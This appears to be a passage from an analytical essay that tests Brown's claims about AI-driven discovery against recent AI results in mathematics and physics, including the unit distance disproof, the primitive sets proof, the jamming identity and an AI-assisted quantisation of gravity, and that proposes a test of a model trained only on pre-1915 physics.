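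Suppose that building a theory takes six choices with ten options each, which makes a million possible theories. If consistency checks leave one option at each step, a search has to examine only 60 options and ends with one theory. If they leave three, it examines 3,640 options, which is still easy for a computer, but it ends with 3⁶ = 729 theories that pass every check. Extra copies of the model can't choose between them, because they would all run the same checks, but experiments can. If each experiment ruled out two-thirds of the remaining theories, six would leave just one. These counts assume that the checks work on half-built theories. If they work only on finished ones, the search has to build all million.

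String theorists want to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics, but Brown says it would take a collider the size of a galaxy to see the effects they are looking for. They have to rely instead on mathematical consistency, agreement with known physics where it already works, and perhaps some sense of beauty. They are betting that there are very few consistent theories of gravity, perhaps only one. If so, they may find the right one by thinking, but they never will if the number is unlimited.

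In 2024 Brown explained that some of the best current theories allow a great many "vacuums", states of the universe in which the forces have different strengths and the laws of physics look different. So string theorists could find the right theory and still need experiments to learn which vacuum we live in.

He also told Patel that general relativity and quantum mechanics seem to be "attractors in some sense", though neither is logically inevitable, while other facts about particles seem unpredictable. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, was working well before physicists discovered in the 1990s that neutrinos have mass. A million AI models analyzing the theory beforehand would have had little reason to settle on the right masses. The same difficulty is common in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, where Brown says you often have to do the experiment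 to find out which theory is correct.

### Einstein's wrong prediction

Even with general relativity, thought alone gave the wrong answer at first. Einstein based his early prediction for the bending of starlight on the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. He got an angle of 2GM/c²b, where M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light and b is the distance at which the light passes the Sun's centre. For light that just grazes the Sun, the angle is about 0.87 seconds of arc. The finished theory gives twice that angle, 4GM/c²b, because the early argument included gravity's effect on time but missed an equal contribution from the curvature of space.

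Einstein's wrong answer was based on a true principle and contradicted no existing measurement. A model that checked only for consistency with known facts could easily have accepted it. Einstein corrected the mistake by thinking further, before any expedition had managed to measure the bending of light. But he might have stopped too soon, and only a measurement could show which number was right.

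General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured long before. This gave Einstein a useful check on his finished theory, and an AI model in a data centre could make the same comparison. Brown finds this less satisfying than correctly predicting an unknown number. He has a point, since anyone who knows the number in advance can keep adjusting a theory until it fits, as early astronomers did by adding circles to their descriptions of planetary orbits.

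### Would general relativity still come last?

Brown has not said how his 2024 view that models would reach general relativity last fits with his 2026 account, in which the theory is an extreme case of one built on little evidence. Perhaps the hard part was knowing which facts to start from. Brown says that seeing the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as the clue, when there was "lots of stuff going on", was central to Einstein's genius. Yet in his sketch of a machine search, somebody tells the models to take that equality seriously and to give up simultaneity, and only a person who already knows the theory could give such good instructions.

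A machine might manage without them by trying everything. If physicists in 1905 had a hundred facts that might have been clues, there would be 4,950 pairs to explore, which isn't many for a large number of models. But it would be hard to tell which line of thought was making progress, especially since the right one could produce a wrong prediction along the way. If that is the main obstacle, general relativity could still come late even though the search tree is small.

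## How his claims compare with AI results in mathematics and physics

In July 2026 Brown gave Patel two examples of models doing original mathematics, both on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The better known result came from OpenAI, a competitor of Brown's employer, so he had no commercial reason to praise it.

### The unit distance disproof

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs from the grid by choosing a different distance. For example, two grid points are √65 apart if they differ by 1 in one direction and 8 in the other, or by 4 and 7, since 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² = 65. A point well inside the grid therefore has 16 neighbours at distance √65, but only four at distance 1. If you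 shrink the grid by a factor of √65, the pairs that were √65 apart are now one unit apart. With the best choice of distance, this method gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant.

The fraction C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In symbols, u(n) ≤ n^(1 + o(1)), where u(n) is the largest possible number of pairs and o(1) is a quantity that tends to zero as n grows. The best upper bound anyone had proved was much higher, at about n^(4/3).

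In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. This gain is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as n grows. Nobody could have found it by testing small cases on a computer, because if C were 1, for example, the new exponent would overtake Erdős's only when n had more than 10³⁰ digits.

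The model started from Erdős's construction, in which the grid points can be treated as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Erdős kept to this one number system and used more and more primes. The model instead fixed the primes and moved through an infinite sequence of larger number systems, as Arul Shankar explains in Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. In a larger system, each of those primes splits into more factors, which can be combined into many numbers of size exactly 1. Any two points that differ by such a number are one unit apart. The method fails if the systems become too complicated as they grow, but number theorists already knew of sequences in which they don't.

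Brown says people hadn't disproved the conjecture because they believed it. He told Patel that models will "just waste their time, as a human would understand it" trying to disprove what people presume is true, and that they have "extreme patience" with approaches that look unlikely to work.

The mathematicians who checked the proof largely agree. Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem but never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. Shankar read the model's reasoning and found that most of it went into looking for a counterexample. But Jacob Tsimerman had also looked for one and failed. He had thought of using ever larger number systems, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts take a long time and often come to nothing. Sawin adds that any single number system gives Erdős's old bound again, so nothing suggests that changing systems will help. Patience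 is therefore the stronger part of Brown's explanation, because finding the counterexample took persistence without any sign of progress as well as doubt about the conjecture.

Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that the experts who wrote the paper could have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. She also warns that the result doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the model's patience is less impressive if most of those attempts failed.

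A second system has since reached the central design of OpenAI's solution. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes many AI agents, all running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the problem without internet access. They explored it over 15 rounds, passing partial results and failed attempts from each round to the next, and produced a 22-page draft containing that design. But the researchers chose the problem after OpenAI had solved it, so they already knew that a long search could succeed.

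### The proof that led to new theorems

Brown's other example was an Erdős problem that a model had solved with a proof in ordinary mathematical language. Mathematicians had then used ideas from that proof to prove new theorems. He didn't name the problem, but the description fits #1196, which Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed in 1966.

The problem is about primitive sets, in which no number divides another. The primes are one example, and {4, 6, 9} is another. The conjecture is that if every number in a primitive set is at least x, the sum of 1/(n log n) over all n in the set is at most 1 + o(1) as x grows. According to heise online's *Creative solution*, the best earlier bound, by Jared Lichtman, was about 40% too high. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that Liam Price gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4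 Pro, which found a proof in about 80 minutes.

Price, Lichtman, Terence Tao and five others developed the idea in Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*. They use random walks from a number to its divisors. From 12, for example, you can divide by 2, 3 or 4, with weights log 2, log 3 and log 2. The weights add up to log 12, so dividing each by log 12 gives its probability. Every number on a walk divides the ones before it, so a walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of visiting each member therefore can't add up to more than 1, which is roughly where the 1 in the conjecture comes from.

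The eight mathematicians also used this method to prove a second 1966 conjecture, on chains of numbers in which each divides the next, and a corrected form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had seen as unifying the area. They also found a short new proof of an older theorem. They think mathematicians had overlooked the method since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. This is good support for Brown, because the model's idea was useful beyond the problem Price had given it, although people still had to recognise how widely it applied.

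In his June lecture, Brown described an earlier case in which his team's model and professional mathematicians worked together from the start and produced a paper. According to Video Highlight's summary, the mathematicians valued the model's insights enough to publish with it. The summary doesn't include the paper's title or identify which ideas were the model's, so this case is much weaker evidence than the two Erdős results.

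### The autumn of 2026

By December these results no longer looked exceptional. In October an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) published the proof and a version in Lean. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions. That conjecture is about how little room you need to turn a needle to point in every direction, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

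OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that month. The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which gives you n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. You must decide whether all the conditions can be satisfied together. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but under the hypothesis the number of steps must always grow exponentially with n, and computer scientists had used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard. The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, which grows more slowly than any exponential. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation. An internal Claude model had found the core of it without human input.

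The Exponential Time result fits Brown's account of the unit distance problem, since researchers had relied on the hypothesis for years and had little reason to attack it. But his account doesn't explain the local smoothing proof or the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are spread among the whole numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Most mathematicians believed it, and many had tried to prove it.

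Gowers had drawn this distinction in May. He misheard the unit distance news and spent an evening thinking that a model had proved the conjecture, which he expected to take a major new idea. He was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer reaching one by trying many things and getting lucky. He suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, and guessed that the unit distance disproof needed fairly few. Even so, he bet that progress wouldn't level off soon. The autumn proofs support that bet and suggest that models now have more than patience and a willingness to doubt.

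### "Superhuman explainers"

Brown told Patel that many mathematicians fear a future of "proof machines". He says Tao uses the word "indigestion" for a world in which models produce billions of lines of Lean code that certifies a theorem is true without explaining why. Brown thinks this is unlikely because he expects the same models to become "superhuman explainers" that rework a difficult proof until people can follow it.

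So far people have been able to follow the major proofs, and often to improve them. OpenAI's unit distance proof used many primes at once. After reading it, Sawin saw that one was enough, and the published version takes only a few pages. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens an Anthropic model's proof that two standard problems can be solved slightly faster than computer scientists had assumed. For one of them, deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, the exponent in the running time falls from 2 to 1.9992. Researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of the first, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow.

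This is evidence against the fear of unreadable proofs, but it doesn't show that models are superhuman explainers, because people did much of the simplifying in all these cases. Brown may still turn out to be right, since companies have put far more effort into training models to find proofs than to explain them.

Readable proofs can also be hard to absorb if there are too many of them. Nine mathematicians worked on the companion paper for one counterexample, and in October OpenAI released hundreds of results on a single day. In a blog post, Tao (2026) describes *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* as an effort "to digest and document" what had happened around one problem. A clear proof may also teach little. Thomas Bloom thought the unit distance result would disappoint some geometers because it contained no powerful new geometric tool.

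Physics may be more vulnerable to this problem. Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, asks what happens if AI gives physicists answers they can't understand. Lean can verify a proof that no one can follow, but physicists with a theory they can't follow would have to rely on its predictions, and wouldn't know when to stop trusting them.

### A renaissance for whom?

Video Highlight calls the period of joint work that Brown expects a "collaborative renaissance". The primitive sets paper is a good example. But many young mathematicians expect to miss this period. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Nearly all of them answered before OpenAI's mass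 release of results in October.

The survey measures expectations rather than lost jobs, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. It doesn't contradict Brown's prediction that many old questions will be answered soon. But students usually build a career by solving problems that established professors don't have time for, and AI models can now work on those problems. Even in a golden age for mathematics, it could be a bad time to start a career in the field, and Brown's prediction doesn't address careers.

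### A proof about packed spheres

In 2024, Brown told Patel that it was useless to ask a model to quantise gravity, which is the hardest kind of problem in theoretical physics. Models have since done well on an easier kind, where physicists already have the equations.

If you pack marbles into a box more and more tightly, at some density they lock into a rigid heap, a transition physicists call jamming. In 2014 Giorgio Parisi, who later won a Nobel Prize, Francesco Zamponi and three colleagues described it with three numbers, a, b and c. They calculated that a = 0.29213… and b = 0.70787…, which add up to 1 to the precision they could compute, but they couldn't prove that the sum was exactly 1. The proof mattered because other physicists had reached matching predictions by a separate argument about the forces between the spheres, and the two arguments are consistent if a + b = 1.

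In June 2026, Parisi and Zamponi finally proved the identity in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*. They write that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 "essentially derived the proof by itself". In a conversation of 40 prompts, Claude first wrote a program to check the sum to high precision, and the physicists asked it for a proof only at the end.

The main step is short. The theory includes an equation for a function p, and another function, f, that falls from 1 to 0. Claude multiplied the equation for p by f(1 − f) and integrated, which gave

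c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K,

where D, N and K are three integrals. The 2014 theory already implied that D = 2N, so the left side is zero. K is positive, so a + b must equal 1. The hard part was thinking of f(1 − f), and then proving that f always stays between 0 and 1, so that K can't vanish.

Parisi and Zamponi supplied the problem, the equations and strong numerical evidence that the answer was 1. They also found inconsistencies in an early version, which Claude corrected, and cut some passages they thought obscure and unnecessary. *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math* (Skuse, 2026) quotes a reaction that the work had "significantly shifted my perspective" on what models can do in theoretical physics. The result is impressive, but it is a mathematical proof within an existing theory. Checking it required no experiment, and the physicists already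 knew which statement to prove.

### A quantum theory of gravity

Five months later, a physicist used an AI model to work on the problem that Brown had thought hopeless. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a way to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics.

The usual approach starts with a fixed spacetime and treats gravity as small quantum ripples on it. When physicists calculate how the ripples affect one another, they get infinities they can't remove. Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford, starts instead with a region bounded by two cones of light, one spreading out from an early event and the other closing in on a later one. He doesn't fix the spacetime in advance. Einstein's equations constrain what can happen on the region's boundaries. Chandrasekaran solves these constraints first, then applies quantum mechanics to whatever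 is still free to vary. He builds larger regions by joining small ones along their shared boundaries.

He calculates, for example, the chance that a pair of gravitons, the particles of gravity, appears and disappears on a light cone. The usual expansion gives infinity, but his method gives a finite answer. He also recovers the standard formula for a black hole's entropy and a small correction to it that Ashoke Sen had found by a different method. Finally, he shows that Einstein's equations reappear at low energies.

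In his acknowledgements, Chandrasekaran credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to develop "several of the calculations and proofs" in a "back and forth collaboration" that took many months and about 400 million tokens. OpenAI paid for the computing, and he thanks his "OpenAI colleagues", so he has ties to the company whose model he praises. He doesn't say which calculations came from the model, or whether it suggested any of the main ideas. The paper therefore shows that a model can be useful to an expert on quantum gravity, which is more than Brown found in 2024, but not that a model could produce such a theory on request.

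It is also unclear whether the theory describes nature. Sen's correction and Einstein's equations are good checks, but any rival theory would have to pass them too, and physicists knew both in advance, as they knew Mercury's orbit before general relativity. Chandrasekaran reaches new conclusions, such as that the area of a region's boundary can take only certain separate values, but no experiment comes close to measuring that.

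### Testing a model on the physics of 1915

Brown's hardest case, general relativity, needs a different kind of test. Researchers would train a model only on texts from before 1915, give it the physics that Einstein had, and see whether it arrived at the theory. The answer would be easy to check, because a correct theory should predict both the bending of starlight and Mercury's orbit without being adjusted to fit them.

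Getting a fair result would be much harder. The surviving text from before 1915 is a small fraction of what today's models are trained on. A model trained on so little might fail because it reasoned poorly in general, not because relativity in particular was too hard to discover. Researchers could add modern mathematics to make up the difference, but much of modern geometry developed alongside Einstein's theory and might reveal it. They would also have to remove later prefaces and footnotes from reprinted books, and avoid prompts that point to the right clue.

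A failure would therefore be hard to interpret, but a success with neutral prompts would be strong evidence for Brown. Researchers could run the same kind of test on more recent discoveries, which would mean excluding much less training data. The *Stellar Colosseum* experiment comes close to this for mathematics, if Gemini's training data ended before OpenAI's announcement. An equivalent for physics would use a theory that experiments have since confirmed and a model whose training data ended just before anyone proposed the theory.
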